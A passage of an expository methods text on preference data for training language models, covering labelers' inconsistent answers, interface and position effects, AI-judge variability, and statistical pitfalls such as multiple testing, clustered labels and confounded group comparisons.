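A developer who used rankings for the evaluation would conclude that rankings make better training data, by 5.9 points. One who used ratings would find ratings ahead by 0.7 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with 553 prompts. If two companies had run these evaluations with their own labelers, they might have attributed the different results to the labelers.

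### What repeated questions measure

People also change their answers when the interface stays the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers who train models on human feedback should check whether a label reflects a preference at all. They divide labels into four categories:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to respond.
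- A *constructed preference* is one that the labeler forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may change with the wording or the occasion.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread response or a misunderstood scale.
- A *genuine preference* reflects a real taste or value, though it may still be unsettled.

The first category comes from political science. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some policy questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report.

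To find such labels in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where a participant had rated nearly the same material more than once. They found 683 pairs of ratings, 136 of which (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The 20% figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical prompts and responses. In 44 of those 65, the same model had written both responses. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

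The scores in the 44 cases differ by 35 points on average, the same as the average gap Kirk and colleagues found between different people who rated identical text. The two averages aren't comparable, because the 44 cases exclude every repeat with a gap under 15 points, while the average for different people includes small gaps. We therefore can't conclude that people disagree with themselves as much as with others. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report the total number of exact repeats, so the rate of inconsistency on identical text is unknown. They also state that the typical participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, but this figure seems to come from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs matched only on the prompt. Those pairs can contain different answers, which a person can score differently without being inconsistent.

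The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based this on the content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting. But PRISM participants scored each reply beside others, so a greeting's score could also have changed because the replies shown with it were different.

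Within-labeler variation matters because two labelers with identical tastes will still disagree if neither answers consistently. For each preference pair, let p be the probability that one labeler chooses response A, and q the probability that another does. If every answer is independent of the others, then averaging over the pairs gives:

disagreement between the two labelers − average disagreement of each with themselves = average of (p − q)²

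Suppose two labelers disagree on 20% of pairs, and each changes 20% of their own answers when asked again. The right-hand side is zero, so these pairs reveal no difference in the labelers' tastes. If they disagreed on 30% of pairs, the right-hand side would be 0.10, and their probabilities of choosing A would typically differ by √0.10, or about 32 percentage points. The raw disagreement rate doesn't separate inconsistency from differences in taste, and collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the part due to inconsistency doesn't shrink.

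The formula also works for groups if p and q are the shares of each group that choose A. The baseline is then how often two random members of the same group disagree. Researchers can ask each person the same question more than once to separate the part of that baseline due to people's inconsistency from the part due to lasting differences between them.

Random changes of mind affect a difference between group averages less, because they mostly cancel out over many labels. They widen the margin of error and can weaken a preference, but they can't reverse it.

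AI judges also give inconsistent verdicts when they compare the same responses repeatedly. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict, though for most pairs the share was far lower. If ties are rare, two single runs would therefore disagree on between 13.6% and 23.5% of pairs. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and varied the order of the responses, so judges should be more consistent when one response is clearly better and the order is fixed. The newer AI judges that Wedgwood and colleagues tested disagreed with people on about 30% of pairs, and some of that disagreement could come from inconsistency in the judges, the people or both.

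### Noise that cancels and shifts that don't

An interface can add random variation to answers or shift them in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found examples of both in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to fulfill various requests. They picked out seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs to differ only in wording. The table gives the average harm score for each wording, out of 100.

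| Subject of the request | First wording | Second wording | People whose two scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

About as many people changed their scores sharply for the app as for the reactor. The app changes went in both directions and canceled out, while the reactor changes lowered the average by 15 points. If one group had read the first reactor request and another group the second, the first group would have looked more cautious. Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point drop, because its standard error would be only about 5 points even if every difference of over 30 points had been a full 100 points.

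Ghafouri and colleagues caution that a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and that others might see a real difference in the wording. Seven pairs are also too few to show how common such shifts are. Overall, 36% of PluriHarms comparisons differed by at least 15 points, but that figure includes the four pairs of requests that the researchers judged to differ in substance, where people had good reason to give different scores.

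People use numerical scales differently, which can shift a group's average. Suppose 60% of each of two groups agree that a response is helpful and 40% disagree. On a five-point scale, the first group's members choose 5 or 1, averaging 3.4, and the second group's choose 4 or 2, averaging 3.2. The gap disappears if everyone answers yes or no. Comparing one person's scores for two responses removes much but not all of this problem. PRISM's ranking counted scores within five points as a tie, so a group that used a narrow part of the slider would have produced more ties.

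Forced choices can exaggerate the influence of superficial features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), AI judges changed about 35% of their pairwise choices when the researchers added distracting features that the judges favored, compared with 9% of absolute scores. The same judge would therefore seem to favor those features more when comparing responses than when scoring them one by one. The experiment didn't test whether people show a difference of that size.

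Without a tie option, labelers have to choose even when they see no difference. In Yagubyan's experiment, AI judges scored the two responses separately, and the scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average, yet the judges often picked the same winner repeatedly. Forced choices add noise if labelers break ties at random, but they shift the results if labelers break ties by choosing the longer response or the one on the left. Allowing ties and then dropping them makes preferences look stronger, which is also a possible cause of the gap between MultiPref's experts and non-experts.

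**Response order.** Random ordering turns a position bias into noise. Suppose phone users choose the first response in 20% of pairs without reading the second, and otherwise choose the longer response 70% of the time. With random ordering, the longer response wins 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66% of pairs. If it always comes first, it wins 76%, and if it always comes second, it wins 56%. The bias can be large. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 47.1% of choices depended on the order.

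Measuring position bias requires knowing what the labels mean. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response, based on "A" winning the majority on 21 of 29 questions. But the inconsistency figures are calculated from the same counts of A and B. If A means whichever response came first, a judge that always preferred one text would appear to switch its preference in half the trials. If A means one particular text, its wins may reflect its quality. Inconsistency was low on most questions, which suggests that A means a particular text. If so, the 21 wins aren't evidence of position bias.

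Different guidelines usually shift a group's answers, because everyone who follows them changes in the same direction. The word "helpful" could mean informative to one group and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating questions won't reveal this, because each group can apply its own meaning consistently. AI judges are sensitive even to changes meant to be neutral. A second prompt with an equivalent instruction changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tested.

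Paid labelers have to answer every item, even when they have no preference, which adds noise. Volunteers can leave without voting, so their votes probably come more often from people who care about the difference between the responses. This makes preferences look stronger, and it can also shift them if the people who care want something different from the people who don't. Paying by the task might also shift preferences by rewarding the use of quick cues such as length. PRISM paid its participants and Chatbot Arena relies on volunteers, so neither dataset alone can show how large these effects are.

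Translation errors add noise if they vary from text to text, but they bias the results if they share a direction. For example, if a translator regularly softens insults, readers of the translation will look more tolerant of offensive responses. This could have happened in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used machine translation to show English material to German participants. A native speaker checked that the meaning was the same, which should catch gross errors but may miss small differences in tone.

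### Demographic groups and rating scales in one study

Ali and colleagues studied demographic differences and design choices. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who rated responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The paper describes everyone as seeing the same set of items, but each person rated only five of the 1,761, and each item had about three raters, so the groups shared a pool of items but didn't judge all the same ones. The regression includes terms for the participants and for the texts they rated, as do the crossed models fitted to offensive-language labels.

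Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are most likely differences in odds rather than in points on the scale. If women called a response toxic half the time, 18% lower odds would mean men did so 45% of the time.

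The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on different versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their outputs. The table shows how much each choice of training data reduced that score.

| Training data | Alternative | Further reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | Men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point answers | Two-point answers | 0.044 |
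| All the ratings for each item | Only the majority rating | 0.084 |

Changing the scale mattered about as much as changing the gender of the raters, and changing how the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all. Using only the items on which everyone agreed achieved little, but that version also had far less data because raters disagreed on about 85% of items.

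These results don't show how people would answer on different scales. All the participants used a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the answers to three or two points afterwards, dropping neutral answers from the two-point version. Someone who chooses "agree" from five options might have chosen differently from two. Ali and colleagues also varied the group and the scale in separate experiments, rather than training on men's and women's ratings under each scale, so the results can't show whether a coarser scale changes the gap between men and women.

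### Assigning the interface at random

Researchers can separate the labelers' effect from the interface's by assigning interfaces at random within each group, while everyone judges the same preference pairs. In an invented example, experts and non-experts choose the longer response at these rates:

| | Slider | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 66% |
| Non-experts | 64% | 70% |

If the only data came from experts using sliders and non-experts making forced choices, the gap would be 10 points. The full table shows that 4 of those points come from the labelers and 6 from the interface. The gap between the groups is 4 points in both columns, so it doesn't depend on the interface. If non-experts had chosen the longer response 74% of the time under forced choice, the gap would have been 4 points with sliders and 8 with forced choice. A report should then give both figures, because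 a single "expert effect" would describe neither interface.

Finding out whether the gap depends on the interface takes more data than measuring the average gap. With 1,000 independent labels in each cell, the standard error is about 1.5 points for the average gap and 3 points for the difference between the two interfaces' gaps.

Repeating some items gives a baseline for how often labelers change their own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency, which at those rates requires roughly 190 to 400 items per person. Comparing groups requires fewer repeats per person because the researcher can pool them. If 50 experts each answer five items twice and repeat 80%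 of their choices, the standard error of that rate is about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if some experts are much more consistent than others. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so the gap between repeats matters.

When labelers are asked the same questions again, half of the repeats should use the other interface (rating instead of ranking, or the reverse). If labelers change 20% of their answers when the interface stays the same and 27% when it changes, the additional 7 points are due to the interface. Bansal and colleagues couldn't make this calculation for people, because no worker used both interfaces.

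Researchers shouldn't discard labelers just because they seem inconsistent. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a subject such as privacy, relative to that person's scores in general. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones on the same subject would also score as inconsistent. Repeating identical items avoids this problem. Demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in the measure, so there is no sign that one demographic group in PluriHarms was much less consistent than another.

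Some conditions are harder to randomize than others. A researcher can randomize the scale, the tie option, the order and the guidelines for almost anyone, but can randomize the language only for people who read both languages. Bilingual people may judge differently from monolingual people, so their results may not apply to them. Similarly, offering money to a random subset of volunteers shows how pay affects volunteers, but not how volunteers differ from people who would label only for money.

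## Testing hundreds of candidate principles for a group difference

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead when researchers repeat it for hundreds of principles and report the most striking results. Studies that extract principles from preference data run this risk because a language model can propose hundreds of principles from a modest number of preference pairs.

For a study of bias in preference data in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, researchers tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They handpicked those that looked like undesirable biases and retested them on 13,253 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. For 19 handpicked principles, the paper gives the share of pairs to which each applies and its accuracy, meaning the share of those pairs in which it selects the winning response. The paper gives no confidence intervals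 or significance tests for these results, so readers have to work out which differences between datasets could be due to chance.

Some of the percentages come from very few pairs. Favoring the response that "assigns sole blame without context" matched 80% of the labels in AlpacaEval, 54% in Chatbot Arena and 41% in PRISM, but the principle applied to only about five AlpacaEval pairs. The paper prints figures in gray when they are based on fewer than 50 pairs.

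### How many false differences to expect

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. Researchers who call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05 accept a 5% chance of a false positive on each test where no real difference exists. If two groups have identical preferences, testing 400 principles will produce about 20 false positives on average.

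A shorter list can require just as many tests. Findeis and colleagues compared five sets of MultiPref labels on 40 traits. Five sets form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on every trait also takes 400 tests.

Choosing the direction of a test after seeing the result doubles the number of false positives. Findeis and colleagues choose the direction for each trait from the sign of its strength. If the strength is positive, they test whether labelers chose the response with more of the trait over half the time, and if it is negative, under half the time. Before any correction, this procedure flags 10% of the traits that have no effect, rather than 5%, because chance can produce an extreme result in either direction. Doubling each p-value fixes the problem.

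### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 400 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/400 = 0.000125. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less.

Whether a group difference counts as significant depends on which tests the researchers correct for. When Findeis and colleagues compared families of newer models, they divided the 0.05 significance threshold by 40 times the number of models in the family, which gives 0.05/160 for the four Claude models. Movva and colleagues looked for demographic differences in Community Alignment by fitting two regressions for each feature. In the first, the feature had the same effect on everyone's choices, and in the second, its effect could differ between groups. They then tested whether the second fitted better. They corrected only for the number of features, not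 for having tried five characteristics (age, country, education, gender and politics).

Seventeen results passed their threshold. Testing 31 features against five characteristics made 155 tests, so a Bonferroni correction for all of them would set the threshold at 0.05/155 = 0.00032. Only 11 of the 17 results pass it.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results called significant. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. The table shows this comparison for some of the 17 results.

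| Rank | Characteristic | Feature whose effect differs | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | Below 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | Education | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | 0.00008 | 0.0032 |
| 11 | Politics | No emphasis on community or relationships | 0.00020 | 0.0035 |
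| 12 | Gender | Personal well-being and relaxation | 0.00039 | 0.0039 |
| 15 | Education | No emphasis on technology | 0.00072 | 0.0048 |
| 17 | Politics | No discussion of food | 0.0015 | 0.0055 |

The researcher finds the last rank at which the p-value is below its threshold and accepts every result up to that rank, including any with p-values above their own thresholds. Here all 17 results pass. On average, at most 5% of the results accepted this way will be false. That error rate is reasonable for a list of leads to investigate, but a published claim about one demographic group needs the stricter standard.

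Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, report results with and without Benjamini–Hochberg correction, noting that researchers don't agree on a best practice. On the DICES-350 safety labels, they measured how much members of a demographic group agreed with one another, how much they agreed with everyone else, and the ratio of the two. They applied the three measures to ten groups defined by age, gender or race and ten defined by race and gender together. Of the 60 results, 17 were significant without correction and two with it. Those two were a high ratio among White men and high agreement between Latina women and everyone else.

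### Principles that say nearly the same thing

Many candidate principles are near-duplicates or opposites. In the 19 published by *Inverse Constitutional AI*, favoring the "overly lengthy" response matched 57.1% of Chatbot Arena labels, and favoring the "more concise and structured" one matched 42.9%. The two figures add up to 100%, and their counterparts in the other two datasets come within half a point of that, so the two principles express a single finding. Findeis and colleagues checked how often their 40 traits pick the same response and found similar overlaps. For example, responses that the trait annotator judged more factually correct also tended to be better structured, more verbose and more confident.

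Overlap between principles makes false positives cluster, though their average number stays the same. Suppose 400 principles express only 50 ideas, each in eight equivalent wordings. Testing them at the 5% level still produces 20 false positives on average, but they come in groups of eight. If all 400 principles were independent, 40 significant results would be far more than chance is likely to produce. With only 50 distinct ideas, false positives on five of them would produce the same 40 results. Prabhakaran and colleagues report many more significant results than chance would predict, but their tests overlap too, since Latina women are also counted among Latino labelers and one of the three measures is calculated from the other two.

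Bonferroni's guarantee holds however much the principles overlap, but overlap makes the correction stricter than necessary. In the example, a threshold of 0.05/50 = 0.001 would be enough, but Bonferroni sets it at 0.000125.

Benjamini–Hochberg counts different wordings of the same idea as separate discoveries. Suppose 400 principles are tested on two groups that really differ in their taste for length, and 30 wordings of that difference have tiny p-values. The threshold at rank 31 is 31 × 0.05/400 = 0.0039, so an unrelated principle can pass with a p-value 31 times larger than Bonferroni would allow. If one false principle passes, it makes up only 3% of the list but half of the distinct ideas on it. The procedure's guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. A version that allows any dependence between the tests divides the thresholds by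 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This is about 5.6 for 155 tests. Under this version, 15 of the 17 results in Community Alignment pass.

Merging near-duplicates before testing removes much of the difficulty, although the lengthy and concise principles both survived the clustering step in *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

### Significant in one group but not in the other

A common mistake is to test a principle separately in each group, find that it is significant in only one, and conclude that the groups differ. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this, because the difference between the groups is never tested. The principle of favoring the response that "presents a definitive stance without nuance" is an example. The p-values below are calculated from the published percentages and test whether accuracy differs from 50%.

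| | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to which the principle applies | 70 | 583 |
| Accuracy | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| p-value | 0.15 | 0.0006 |

The principle is significant in Chatbot Arena and not in AlpacaEval, yet its accuracy is slightly higher in AlpacaEval. Chatbot Arena simply has eight times as many relevant pairs. To compare the two, we have to test the difference itself. With accuracies a₁ and a₂ measured on n₁ and n₂ separate pairs:

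z = (a₁ − a₂) / √[a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂]

Here z is 0.015/0.062 = 0.24, which gives a p-value of about 0.8. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −11 to +14 points, so the data can't show whether the two groups of labelers differ. If both groups had judged the same pairs, McNemar's test would apply instead of this formula.

A principle can also be significant in both groups and still differ between them. The principle of favoring a numbered list matched 71.6% of labels in PRISM and 62.3% in Chatbot Arena. Both figures are far above chance, and the 9-point gap between them is also highly significant (z = 5.8).

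*GRASP* makes a similar mistake with its DICES-350 results. Only race produced significant results on its own, and the paper takes this to suggest that age and gender don't matter. But the ratio of in-group to outside agreement was a significant 1.14 for Latino labelers and a nonsignificant 1.07 for men. Nobody tested whether race mattered more than gender. With 104 labelers, a nonsignificant result for gender is also weak evidence that gender has no effect.

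### Labels that share a person or a prompt

The formula for z assumes that the labels are independent, but in preference data one person gives many labels and one prompt can appear in several pairs. Findeis and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data with replacement and recalculating the result. They draw individual votes, so 100 votes from one person count the same as one vote each from 100 people.

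In MultiPref, the verbosity strength was 0.30 for the first set of expert labels and 0.37 for the first set of non-expert labels. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.014 for the difference, so z is about 4.9. That would pass a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests. However, each person contributed an average of about 90 labels to a set. When labels from the same person resemble one another, the variance of an average grows by a factor of:

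1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's labels. Suppose annotators' personal rates of choosing the more verbose response have a standard deviation of 7 points. Then ρ is about 0.02, the variance grows by a factor of 2.8, and z falls to about 2.9. The p-value rises to about 0.004, which is not significant after the correction, even for 40 tests. Comparing the two sets pair by pair would recover some precision, but we can't tell from the published intervals whether the gap would persist with different annotators.

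The demographic differences in Community Alignment may have the same weakness. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between individual annotators. The preference for prose over bulleted lists varied the most by far, with a standard deviation of 0.42 on the regression's scale. If two groups of 50 annotators were drawn at random from the same population, the difference between their average effects would have a standard error of 0.42 × √(2/50) = 0.08, no matter how many labels each person gave. A test that treated 10,000 labels per group as independent would put the standard error at about 0.03 and could flag a chance difference as demographic.

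The six smallest p-values among the 17 results all belong to the five features that varied most between individuals. We'd expect this if the test had mistaken individual variation for group differences, but also if real group differences caused some of the variation. Repeating the test with annotators as the unit would help separate the two explanations. Movva and colleagues did resample annotators elsewhere in the paper, to compute the intervals in an experiment on personalizing reward models.

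*GRASP* uses a permutation test because many labels share a labeler or an item. The researchers keep every label attached to the person who gave it and the item it describes, then shuffle the demographic profiles among the people. One person's 350 labels might now be attributed to a young Asian man instead of an older White woman. They recalculate the measure after each of many shuffles and count how often the result is more extreme than the real one. An unusually strict person stays strict in every shuffle, so the shuffled results show how large a gap such people can create by chance.

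As printed, the test's formula counts only shuffles that are more extreme in the same direction as the real result, so 10% of p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. The number of shuffles also limits how small a p-value can be. If the real arrangement counts as one of the possibilities, as it should, 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001. Passing a Bonferroni threshold for 400 tests requires at least 7,999 shuffles.

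Permutation can also correct for testing many overlapping principles. In each shuffle, the researcher calculates the gap for all 400 principles, divides each by its standard error, and records the largest result. An observed gap, divided by its own standard error, is significant if it exceeds the recorded value in at least 95% of the shuffles. The gaps for near-duplicate principles rise and fall together, so including them barely raises the threshold.

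### Discovering and testing on the same data

Choosing the principles with the largest gaps also exaggerates those gaps. Suppose two groups truly differ by 6 points on a principle, and a study measures the difference with a standard error of 4 points. At the 5% threshold, the study detects the difference about a third of the time, and when it does, the measured gap averages 10 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests, it detects the difference only 1% of the time, and the measured gap averages 17 points. The correction reduces false positives but increases the exaggeration, because only measurements far above the true difference pass.

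*GRASP* proposes a diversity sensitivity index to help researchers decide which kinds of diversity to prioritize when recruiting labelers. For a characteristic such as region, the index takes each group's ratio of agreement among members to agreement with outsiders and reports the highest. In D3, a dataset of offensiveness ratings by 4,309 people, the highest value was 2.23, for people over 50 from the Chinese cultural sphere, and the next was 2.17, for people who gave their gender as neither man nor woman. These groups had 104 and 41 members. Small groups produce noisier ratios, and a characteristic that divides people into more groups has more chances to produce a high one. *GRASP* treats the index as significant whenever the ratio of the top group is significant, without correcting for the fact that the group was selected for having the highest ratio.

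Movva and colleagues make a milder version of this mistake when they check their feature descriptions. A language model proposes five descriptions of each feature, and the researchers keep the one that correlates best with the feature on 300 held-out pairs. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of features, but not for the five attempts at each. Correcting for all 160 attempts across 32 features would raise the correlation needed to pass only from about 0.18 to 0.21. The average correlation was 0.33, so most descriptions would probably still pass.

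Retesting on new data removes the exaggeration. *Inverse Constitutional AI* was right to retest its chosen principles on a larger collection, provided that the new pairs didn't include the original 1,000. Retesting also leaves fewer tests to correct for. When 19 principles are compared across three pairs of datasets, the correction covers 57 tests rather than 1,200, but only if the researchers chose the 19 before seeing the new results.

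### A procedure for comparing groups

1. **Split the data.** Put all the labels from one person in the same part, and do the same for prompts as far as possible. If one talkative labeler appears in both parts, that person's habits can suggest a principle in the first and then confirm it in the second.

2. **Fix the list of principles.** Use the first part to extract principles, merge near-duplicates, and write down which groups to compare on which principles. Detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time takes about 1,570 independent labels per group for one principle, 3,310 for 40 and 4,380 for 400. If a principle applies to only a tenth of pairs, these numbers grow tenfold.

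3. **Test the difference itself.** On the second part, calculate the gap between the groups for each principle, using the same mix of prompts for both.

4. **Resample by labeler and prompt.** Draw labelers at random with replacement within each group, draw prompts the same way, and keep the labels that the drawn people gave on the drawn prompts. Someone drawn twice counts twice. The spread of the recalculated gaps gives an interval that allows for different people and different prompts, and it usually errs on the wide side.

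5. **Permute group labels within matched prompts.** Shuffle group membership only among people who judged the same material. D3 makes this easy, because it consists of batches of 35 posts, each judged in full by at least 24 people. A single batch with three people from each of two regions allows only 20 arrangements, so the test needs many batches. If people judged overlapping but different prompts, they aren't interchangeable, and a model with separate terms for items and labelers is a better choice.

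6. **Report every gap with its interval.** Include the principles that showed no difference. With a million independent labels per group, a gap of 0.3 points would pass the threshold for 400 tests, though it would hardly matter to anyone. An interval from −1 to +1 is good evidence that two groups nearly agree, while the interval from −11 to +14 in the AlpacaEval example is evidence of very little.

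### Why a confounded difference passes

Significance tests can rule out chance as the cause of a gap, but not a confound. The invented morning and evening groups have identical tastes, but they chose the longer response 64% and 46% of the time because they labeled different prompts. Collecting more labels makes the false conclusion that their tastes differ look more certain, with z rising from 2.6 at 100 labels per group to 8.2 at 1,000 and 26 at 10,000.

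One gap in the bias study probably reflects different prompts rather than different labelers. Favoring the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58.0% of labels in PRISM and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. If the pairs are independent, z is about 7.4. Chance would produce such a gap about once in ten trillion tries, so the result would survive a correction for millions of tests. But the principle applied to 46% of pairs in PRISM and 10% in Chatbot Arena, which suggests the two datasets contain very different prompts and responses. A neutral answer is probably more welcome in PRISM's conversations about values and controversies than in reply to a practical question.

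An ordinary permutation test has the same limitation. *GRASP* tests the hypothesis that a measure is independent of the labelers' demographic profiles. Everyone in DICES-350 labeled the same conversations, so differences in the material can't make that hypothesis false, but a group's choice of topics can do so in a dataset where people write their own prompts. Shuffling the morning and evening labelers freely would make their 18-point gap look highly significant, whereas shuffling them separately within advice prompts and within look-ups would correctly show no difference. Shuffling within prompt types would still not help if the two groups had also used different interfaces.

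The results from Community Alignment need this kind of check. The effect of emphasizing sustainability differed by annotators' politics, with a p-value below 0.000001. If annotators on the left asked more questions where sustainability was relevant, the same result could appear without any difference in how people judge a given pair of responses. The differences by country are further complicated because Movva and colleagues removed non-English prompts, so annotators from a country where most people write in another language are represented only by their English conversations.
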